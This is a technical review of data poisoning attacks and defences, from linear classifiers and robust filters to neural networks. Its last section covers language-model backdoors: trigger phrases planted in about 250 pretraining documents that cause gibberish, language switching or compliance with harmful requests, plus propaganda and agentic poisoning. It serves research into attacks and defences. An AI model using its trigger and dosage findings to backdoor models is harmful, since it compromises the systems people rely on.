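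A small trusted set is enough to choose λ, even when the model has 2,048 features, because λ is a single number. The choice is still noisy, since an error rate of 5% measured on 171 examples has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. The same λ also applies to every direction, so a penalty large enough to stabilise the flat directions also shrinks the weights on weak but genuine patterns. When data are scarce, there are more flat directions, and stabilising them weakens the genuine patterns more.

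More trusted data did not always help. The attacker in these tests knows the trusted set and tunes the poison to it, and poison tuned to more examples works better on new ones. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that, with retuning, smaller trusted sets gave lower errors on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but higher errors on the colour photographs.

The benefit of a strong penalty also seems to conflict with the Enron results in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks*, where heavier penalties generally made poisoning more damaging. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues reply that the two threat models are too different for a direct comparison. Of the two attackers, only the one in the Enron experiments had to get past a filter.

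### When the poison picks the features

Because the lasso discards features, it looks like a direct cure for a low samples-to-features ratio. But the poisoned data then decide which features survive. Xiao and colleagues measured this on their PDF malware detector by comparing the features that ranked highest before and after poisoning. If two sets of m features, out of d in total, have r in common, their similarity is

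$$\frac{rd - m^2}{m(d - m)}.$$

Identical sets score 1, and sets with no more overlap than chance score 0. Two random sets of 30 from the detector's 114 features would share about eight. Two sets of 30 that share 19 features score 0.5.

For the lasso, the score dropped to nearly zero when poison made up less than 5% of the training data, or fewer than 16 files added to 300. The features it selected were then almost unrelated to its original choice. Ridge regression held up better. Xiao and colleagues explain that the lasso accepts some bias to reduce errors from random variation, whereas an attacker introduces bias on purpose.

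The attacker did not need the real training files, since poison built from a substitute sample worked about as well. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that access to the training data sometimes does matter. It constructs a lasso problem that is safe with high probability against an attacker who cannot see the data, but highly vulnerable to one who can. The attacker who sees the data looks for an "unstable" feature, an irrelevant one that a few added points can make lasso select.

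Chance correlations in the sample help to create such features. If 114 irrelevant features are independent of one another, the strongest chance correlation between any of them and the label is about 0.16 in a sample of 300, as in the PDF task. With 784 features and 800 samples, as in the digit task, it is about 0.12. The digit task has fewer than half as many samples per feature, but its chance correlations are weaker because they shrink with the square root of the sample size and grow only very slowly with the number of features. The ratio n/d is therefore a poor measure of scarcity for feature selection.

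### Training on fewer features

A learner can avoid this problem by dropping features without looking at the training data. Hoang tested this on artificial data with 5,000 honest examples. In the linear regression test, there were 5,000 features, and the true weight on feature j was $1/\sqrt{j}$, so the early features mattered most. The learner kept only the first d features and trained with either the coordinate-wise median or a trimmed mean that discarded k values for each weight.

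Hoang attacked the gradients rather than the data. At every training step, each poisoned gradient pushed the weights directly away from the truth, with its length multiplied by 1,000. As the learner kept more features, the error fell and then rose, eventually exceeding that of a model with all its weights at zero. The best number of features fell as the number of poisoned gradients rose. With the trimmed mean, two poisoned gradients among 5,002 were enough to do serious harm.

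A rough calculation reproduces the rise and fall. The squared weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the first 100 features carry 57% of the signal and the first 1,000 carry 82%. Dropping everything after feature d adds about ln(5,000/d) to the squared error. If each feature kept adds c, the total is lowest at d = 1/c.

Sampling noise contributes about 1/n to c. If poison can shift each weight by about ε, it contributes ε². Ignoring constants, the best number of features is

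$$d = \frac{1}{1/n + \varepsilon^2}.$$

With 5,000 examples, this gives 5,000 features without poison, 3,300 at ε = 1% and 370 at 5%. Ten times as many examples would raise the last figure only to about 400. At a fixed poisoned fraction, more data soon stops justifying a larger model, as Hoang also argues from the theorem. Hoang, however, conjectures that the best number of features depends on 1/ε rather than 1/ε².

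The sketch cannot explain how two gradients out of 5,002 did so much harm. Flat directions are a likely reason. With 5,000 features, the learner has exactly one sample per feature, and along some directions the honest gradients do little to counteract the poisoned ones.

For the same reason, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of features from that of the ratio of samples to features. With n fixed at 5,000, going from 100 features to 5,000 lowers n/d from 50 to 1. The logistic regression runs help a little, because they stopped at 1,000 features, or five samples per feature, and less than 1% poison still badly damaged the coordinate-wise median. But those models overfitted even without poison.

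Hoang also tested real images, converting each MNIST or Fashion-MNIST image into d random features. Each feature was a random weighted sum of the image's pixels, squashed to between 0 and 1. Hoang then trained a linear classifier for all ten classes on these features with the trimmed mean. The loss followed the same U-shape as d increased, with poison at 1% or less. In the mildest attack, each batch of 1,000 images contained one poisoned gradient. The loss was cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the curves do not show how many more images the classifier got wrong.

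Real poisoned images might do less damage than the gradient attacker, who can choose any gradient direction and change it at every step. Under this model, an image can only produce gradients proportional to its feature values, which are all positive, and the attacker has to fix the image before training starts.

The artificial test also favours the defender, because the learner is given the order of the features by importance. With real data, someone has to find that order, and if they use the poisoned training set, they face the problem Xiao and colleagues described.

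### Filtering with trusted examples

Paudice and colleagues proposed a filter in the same paper as their attack. It works on each class separately:

1. Take a set of trusted examples of the class and give each a score for how unusual it is, such as its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour.
2. Set a threshold that 99% of the trusted examples fall below.
3. Score every untrusted training example with that label in the same way, and discard those above the threshold.

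They compared five scores. Two measure distances to 20 randomly chosen trusted points instead of the whole set. Another, the local outlier factor, compares how densely points are packed around an example with how densely they are packed around its neighbours. The table gives the test errors for three scores at the 99% threshold. The last two columns compare the error at 20% poisoning with the clean error of the unfiltered classifier.

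| Task | Filter | ε = 0 | ε = 5% | ε = 10% | ε = 20% | Multiplier | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | None | 11.2% | 16.0% | 17.4% | 19.5% | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Spam | Fifth neighbour | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 1.02 | 0.2 |
| Spam | Nearest of 20 | 11.3% | 11.3% | 11.4% | 11.6% | 1.04 | 0.4 |
| Spam | Local density | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 0.99 | −0.1 |
| Digits | None | 3.7% | 8.7% | 21.0% | 39.1% | 10.6 | 35.4 |
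| Digits | Fifth neighbour | 3.9% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Digits | Nearest of 20 | 3.9% | 6.2% | 7.2% | 7.0% | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Digits | Local density | 4.1% | 6.6% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 2.1 | 4.2 |

The filters undid nearly all the damage to the spam classifier. On digits, they prevented about 90% of the increase in error at 20% poisoning, but only about half of it at 5%. The local density score worked best on spam and worst on digits, which Paudice and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of estimating densities in many dimensions. When this score was used with a stricter threshold that also discards a tenth of the clean images, the digit error reached 15.5%.

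The trusted sets were as large as the training sets, with 200 emails and 800 digits. A defender with 800 trusted digits could therefore discard the untrusted data, train on the trusted images alone and expect an error of about 3.7%, compared with 7.0% after filtering. For spam, the two options give almost the same error. The experiment shows that a filter can recognise this kind of poison, but at these sizes the defender gains nothing from using it. The result for 20 reference points is more encouraging because it suggests that a much smaller trusted set might be enough, although the threshold still came from the full set.

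The attacker also made no effort to get past the filter, unlike those in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks*.

### Why unusual points are hard to recognise

In many dimensions, honest points are all about equally far from one another. In the spherical clouds of the worked example, two honest points from the same class are about 39.6 units apart with 784 features, with a standard deviation of about 1 unit. If an attacker takes a point from the other class, whose centre is 4 units away, and gives it the wrong label, its typical distance to the honest points with that label is 39.8, which is a fifth of a standard deviation more. With 54 features, the typical distance is 10.4 between honest points and 11.1 for the mislabelled point, which is easier to notice but still well within the normal range.

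More trusted data hardly helps, because the nearest of 400 trusted points would be about 37.0 units away and the nearest of 4,000 about 36.5. The difficulty comes from the number of features rather than the ratio of samples to features.

Real digits are easier to defend than these clouds. Adjacent pixels vary together and many border pixels never vary, so a clean 7 probably has much closer neighbours than the model predicts, and an optimised poisoned image that breaks the usual pattern stands out.

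Some other classical filters depend on the ratio of samples to features. One kind divides each deviation by the normal variation in its direction, which requires the covariance matrix. With 400 images per class and 784 pixels, the sample has no variation in at least 385 directions, so any new image that deviates in one of them looks infinitely unusual, whether it is clean or poisoned. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) note in *Sever* that a standard robust estimator of this matrix applies only when there are more than twice as many samples as features.

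RANSAC, another possible defence, fits models to small random subsets in the hope of drawing one without outliers. Each subset needs at least as many points as there are features. At 5% poisoning, about one in 20 random sets of 54 emails is free of poison. For the digit task, the learner would have to draw 784 of the 840 images and miss all 40 poisoned ones, which has a probability below 1 in $10^{50}$.

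Label flips are hard to filter because every flipped example is a genuine one with the wrong label. In Paudice and colleagues' spam test at ε = 20%, the nearest-of-20 filter cut the error under the optimised attack from 19.5% to 11.6%, but the error under label flipping only from 18.0% to 14.9%, so the cruder attack did more harm once the defender filtered. On digits, the filter did mitigate carefully chosen flips. A spam message reduced to 54 yes-or-no features looks much more like a legitimate message than a 7 looks like a typical 1, so class separation seems to matter more here than the number of samples.

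### Filtering gradients instead of features

Sever, the method named in the title of the paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues, filters training examples by their effect on the model rather than by how unusual their features are. It first trains a model on all the data and computes each example's gradient at the fitted weights. It then applies the variance filter described earlier to these gradients, removes some of the most extreme examples, and retrains. It repeats these steps until the variation in the gradients falls below a set level, and it requires no trusted examples.

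On the Enron spam data with 1% poison from the strong attacks described in the previous section, Sever kept the error at 7.4%, compared with 3% on clean data. The other filters in the test let the error reach between 13.4% and 20.5%. On a regression task in drug design with 10% outliers, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.23 on clean data and 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives.

The Enron result is surprising because the theory behind Sever requires far more data. Its guarantee does not get worse as the number of features grows, but it requires a sample size of order d/ε, up to logarithmic factors. At 1% poisoning, that means roughly 100 samples per feature, and Enron has 0.81.

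Scarce data can hide poison from Sever. In the earlier least-squares calculation, training on m identical poisoned points reduces the model's error on them to 1/(1 + mq) of its original value, where q is 0.37 for the spam filter's dimensions and 49 for the digit classifier's. Forty copies of one poisoned digit therefore keep about 1/2,000 of their original error, while a typical honest digit keeps 1/50. Gradients are proportional to these remaining errors, so the poison would look more ordinary than the honest images. In the spam filter, ten copies of a poisoned email keep 21% of their original error and an honest message keeps 73%, a much smaller relative gap.

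This calculation applies to least squares without a penalty. A penalty stops the model from fitting every point and so preserves some of the evidence. But Diakonikolas and colleagues report the same tendency in practice. Coordinated poisoned points often have a lower loss under the trained model than real data do, so simply limiting the influence of high-loss points fails.

### What the defender has to supply

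| Defence | What it needs | Price on clean data | Effect of few samples per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retuned penalty | 171 to 1,000 trusted examples in the tests | Very small | A heavier penalty removes more of the real pattern |
| Fewer features with a trimmed mean | The number of poisoned points and a reliable ranking of features | The signal in the dropped features | The learner can keep fewer features, and the data give a less reliable ranking |
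| Distance filter | 200 or 800 trusted examples in the tests | About 0.2 points | Density and covariance estimates fail, though simple distances can still work |
| Sever | A bound on how much honest gradients vary | Depends on how many honest points it removes | The model fits the poison and hides it |

Of these, only the trimmed mean requires the defender to know how many points are poisoned. An underestimate leaves poisoned gradients in the average, and an overestimate discards clean ones. Sever requires only a bound on the number of poisoned points, but a defender without trusted data has to guess that bound from a sample that may be poisoned.

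A defender with a few hundred trusted examples probably gets more from them by tuning λ than by building a filter, because λ is one number and building a filter requires describing a whole class. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues leave combining the two to future work. Voting over shards needs neither trusted data nor an estimate of ε, but it divides a sample that is already too small. Splitting the 800 digits into 100 shards would leave each model with eight training images.

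## Neural networks, language models and hidden triggers

Most of the models discussed so far had one weight per feature, so they had as many parameters as features. A neural network can have many more, because it passes the features through layers of intermediate units, each with its own weights. It can have hundreds of parameters for every training example. If having little data relative to parameters made models fragile, these networks should be the easiest to damage.

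### A network that barely moved

Muñoz-González and colleagues found the opposite in their test on the digits 1, 5 and 6. They also attacked a convolutional network, which slides small sets of weights across an image. The network had more than 450,000 parameters, or about 450 per training image, while the logistic regression had 2,355, or 2.4 per image. Ten poisoned images more than doubled the logistic regression's error, to 4.3%, but raised the network's error only slightly, a change that was not significant over five random splits of the data.

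They also attacked a small network with ten hidden units, which had roughly ten times as many parameters as a linear classifier on the same data. On spam, the network's error reached 25%, compared with 30% for the linear classifiers. On ransomware, it did about as badly as the linear classifiers.

The attack on the convolutional network may simply have been weak. The search made only two passes over the ten points, and the images it produced look the same as the genuine digits it started from, whereas the images designed against logistic regression are visibly altered. The attack therefore amounted to little more than mislabelling ten digits, and random mislabelling had no substantial effect on the network either. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* describes the attack as ineffective against neural networks, reducing accuracy by less than 1%.

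The network may also be harder to damage. A linear classifier can fit a mislabelled image only by tilting a flat boundary, which changes its predictions elsewhere. A network can bend its boundary around that image and leave the rest unchanged, so spare parameters may keep the poison's effect local. Convolution also uses the same weights at every position, so the parameters have less freedom than their number suggests. The poisoned images that doubled the logistic regression's error had no effect on the network, which fits this explanation.

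### Stronger attacks on deep networks

Later work shows that much of the network's apparent resilience came from the weak search. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, reran the 2017 attack on all ten digits with 42,000 training images and ε at 3%. Against a convolutional network, it ran for 2,153 hours, about three months, and added 0.09 percentage points to the error. Their own attack trains a second network to turn clean images into poisoned ones in batches, and accounts for how the victim's weights will respond. It added 1.11 points in 75 hours.

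In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) first damaged a trained model by changing its weights directly, and used the damaged weights as a target. They then adjusted the poisoned images until their gradients came as close as possible to cancelling the gradients of the clean data at that target, and retrained the model from scratch. At the same ε, this attack added 9.55 points to the convolutional network's error, about a hundred times as much as the 2017 attack.

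The table gives the increase in error for each attack on the ten digits at 3% poisoning, with the error multiplier in brackets. The fully connected network has three layers.

| Model | Clean error | 2017 attack | 2022 attack | 2023 attack, valid pixels | 2023 attack, any pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.65% | 2.53 (1.3) | 2.79 (1.4) | 11.28 (2.5) | 22.97 (4.0) |
| Fully connected network | 1.96% | 0.37 (1.2) | 1.50 (1.8) | 3.25 (2.7) | 6.10 (4.1) |
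| Convolutional network | 0.87% | 0.09 (1.1) | 1.11 (2.3) | 5.87 (7.7) | 9.55 (12) |

Both networks lost fewer percentage points than logistic regression under every attack, which is evidence against the idea that the number of parameters determines the damage. Measured by the ratio of poisoned error to clean error, the convolutional network was the most fragile of the three under the two newer attacks, but it also had by far the lowest clean error. Much larger networks did not do dramatically worse. On CIFAR-10, the 2023 attack raised the error of ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million parameters, or about 300 per training image, from 5.1% to 18.8%. That is an increase of 13.7 points, to 3.7 times the clean error.

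Lu and colleagues also prove a limit on which targets an attacker can reach. In logistic regression, as the discussion of Hoang's lemma noted, the product of the target weights $w$ and a poisoned point's gradient cannot fall below about −0.28. If $\bar{g}$ is the average clean gradient at the target, the attacker therefore needs

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{w^\top \bar{g}}{0.28}.$$

This condition does not include n or d, although both can affect $\bar{g}$. For neural networks, a similar condition is necessary but may not be sufficient. Under that condition, the threshold for the convolutional network's target was an ε of 98%, almost one poisoned image for every clean one. The target weights added 24.8 points of error, and 3% poisoning added nearly two fifths as much, so an attacker can do a lot of damage without reaching the target.

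The number of training examples still seems to matter. In their 2022 paper, Lu and colleagues kept ε at 3% on the digits 1 and 7 and varied the size of the training set. Two older attacks, including the 2017 one, did less damage to larger sets, as did the generative attack on 3s and 5s described earlier. However, both older attacks construct their points one at a time, and a larger set requires more points at the same ε, so a harder search could account for part of the decline in damage.

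A better substitute for d than the number of parameters may be the number of directions along which new inputs vary but the training data barely constrain the model. Extra parameters that don't affect the model's output on ordinary inputs cannot raise the clean error, but an attacker can use them to hide a trigger.

### Directions that clean data leave empty

The blank border pixels in the digit images are a simple example, because the weights on them don't affect predictions on clean images. An attacker who can fill in these pixels during both training and testing can use those weights as a backdoor.

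Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample*, prove that one such point is enough for linear regression and linear classification. Their regression model minimises $\frac{1}{2}|w|^2 + C\sum_i (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2$, where a larger C means a weaker penalty. Suppose the clean data have no component along some direction u, and the attacker adds one point of length η along u with the label 1. The fit then separates into two independent problems. The clean data determine the weights in all other directions, exactly as they would without poison. The weight a along u minimises $\frac{1}{2}a^2 + C(1 - a\eta)^2$, so

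$$a = \frac{2C\eta}{1 + 2C\eta^2}.$$

With C = 1 and η = 10, the weight is about 0.1. Adding 20 units of u to a test input raises its score by 2, enough to turn a −1 into a +1. The formula doesn't include the number of samples or features, so the backdoor works equally well with a hundred clean examples or a million.

If the clean data do vary along u, they counteract the poison, and the attacker must make η large enough to outweigh the clean examples' total component along u. The attacker therefore needs a rough estimate of that total, which grows with the number of samples. With more clean data, the attacker needs a poison point with a larger norm, but still only one point.

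Peinemann and colleagues tested this on Spambase with half the emails as training data and one poisoned point, placed along the direction in which the emails vary least. The classifier's clean error rose from 17.1% to 18.2%, and it gave every test email with the trigger the attacker's label. But the poisoned point was easy to spot because it had a length of 10 in a direction where the emails' standard deviation was about 0.02. A spammer may not be able to write an email that corresponds to such a point, and the same may be true of the trigger.

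Scarce data matter less for a backdoor that does not change predictions on clean inputs. Such a backdoor needs a direction that is empty, or nearly so, in all ordinary data, including new inputs, so collecting more samples does not fill it. The flat directions behind the damage to the Dogfish test set, by contrast, were empty in the training data only by chance, and more samples would have filled them.

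### How the ratio affects a backdoor

In some models, more clean data actually makes a backdoor more reliable. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, analyse ridge regression in the proportional regime. The features are independent noise with variance 1, and the labels, half +1 and half −1, have nothing to do with them. The attacker takes a share θ of all the training examples from those labelled −1, adds a trigger of length α to each, and relabels them +1. When the penalty goes to zero and samples outnumber features, a fresh input carrying the trigger gets a normally distributed score with

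$$\text{mean} = \frac{2\alpha^2\theta}{1 + \alpha^2\theta}, \qquad \text{variance} \approx \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

where γ is d/n and the approximation holds for small θ. The trigger's average push does not depend on γ at all. The noise depends on it through the same factor that multiplied both label noise and poison in the least-squares calculation.

When θ = 1% and α = 5, the mean is 0.4. The attack succeeds when the score is above zero, which happens half the time without poison.

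| Features | Samples | d/n | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 800 | 0.98 | 52% |
| 54 | 200 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 784 | 8,000 | 0.098 | 89% |

At a fixed poisoned share, this reverses the samples-to-features rule. The model with the scarcest data is the hardest to control, because its own noise obscures the trigger's effect. Regularisation can help the attacker for the same reason. With the full MNIST set's d/n of about 0.013 and θ near 1%, Granziol and Flynn find that a stronger penalty tends to make the attack more successful. However, their model has no real classes to learn, so it has no clean accuracy for the attack to affect.

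Flynn and colleagues add real classes and let the attacker use different trigger strengths in training and at test time, when practical limits such as the size of a sticker on a road sign keep the trigger small. They prove that a stronger training trigger helps the attack only up to a point. The one-point formula above shows the same pattern. The weight a is largest when η is 1/√(2C). For C = 1, this means η = 0.71, which gives a = 0.71. At η = 10, a has fallen to 0.1, because a small weight is enough to fit a point that far out. Peinemann and colleagues' attacker makes up for this with a larger trigger at test time, which is impossible for an attacker whose test trigger has a fixed size.

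For squared loss without a penalty, Flynn and colleagues' formula gives a best training strength of about s/√φ, where s is the clean data's standard deviation along the trigger and φ is the poisoned share of all the training data. At 5% poisoning, that is about 4.5 standard deviations. Here d/n affects the amount of noise in the scores, which moderates the attack's success on either side of the peak, but it does not change the training strength at which the peak in attack success occurs.

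Clean accuracy rises as the training trigger gets stronger. With a weak trigger, the poisoned examples look like ordinary mislabelled ones, and the model unlearns part of the difference between the classes. With a strong trigger, the model can fit the wrong labels using the trigger, so it recovers that difference. The recovery improves accuracy only because the difference between the classes competes with sampling noise. Here a low samples-to-features ratio makes ordinary error more sensitive to poison, but an attacker who exploits this sensitivity is using a poorly chosen trigger.

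Flynn and colleagues found the same behaviour in a ResNet-18 trained to tell aeroplanes from cars. They poisoned 5% of the examples, using a two-by-two-pixel patch in the corner as the trigger. The attack worked best when the trigger lay along directions in which the photographs varied little, as Peinemann and colleagues' choice of direction would suggest.

### 250 documents in a language model

Experiments on language models have tested at a much larger scale whether the number or the fraction of poisoned points matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase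 and several hundred random tokens (words or word fragments). The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

They added 100, 250 or 500 such documents at random positions in the training data and trained every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, and the increase in perplexity was above 200 by the end of training.

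The clean data grew with the models, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The poisoned fraction therefore fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest, while the ratio of data to parameters barely changed, and the attack worked equally well. The researchers also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the standard amount of data. This fourfold difference in tokens per parameter also had little effect on the attack.

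The absolute number of poisoned documents predicts these results much better than the fraction does, so an attacker who can plant a fixed number of web pages does not become less effective as training sets grow. The researchers found the same pattern when they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

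As in the linear proofs, the reason may be that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to make the model unlearn the response. But the analogy has limits, since one point is enough in the linear case and 100 documents were too few here. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. In the Pythia runs, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each step contained many of them. The German backdoor did slowly weaken when training continued on clean text alone.

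Larger models also learn more from each example, which could offset some of the dilution by clean data. The constant number may therefore result partly from these two effects balancing. However, the runs with half and double the data suggest that dilution is weak, at least over that fourfold range.

In these experiments, an attack succeeds if it changes what the model writes after a trigger, so they do not measure amplified test error. Normal test data do not contain the trigger, so a backdoored model can have an error multiplier of 1. The finding is therefore compatible with the earlier digit experiments, in which the absolute number of poisoned images predicted the damage poorly. Halder and colleagues did measure language models' performance on clean text, and found that the damage grew with the poisoned fraction.

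The poisoned fraction may also matter more when ordinary text addresses the same question as the poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attack that uses no secret trigger, only comments planted in public discussions to favour one entity over another. Without poison, a model with 65 million parameters preferred the favoured entity 55.3% of the time. That figure rose by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points when the comments made up 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the training tokens. At a given rate, the effect was roughly stable across model sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters, although later instruction training removed more of it from the larger models. For any one model, the number of planted comments rises with the rate, so these figures alone cannot show whether the number or the rate matters.

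The figure of 250 documents also doesn't hold for every attack. The language-model researchers left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), which studies backdoors in models that act as agents, suggests that it can. In one run, poison made up 0.1% of a 4-billion-parameter model's 100-billion-token training set, or roughly 240 times as many tokens as the 250 gibberish documents. Even with 32 attempts at each test case, the attack succeeded on only 0.2% of cases straight after pretraining, and on 22.5% after the model had learned to follow instructions.
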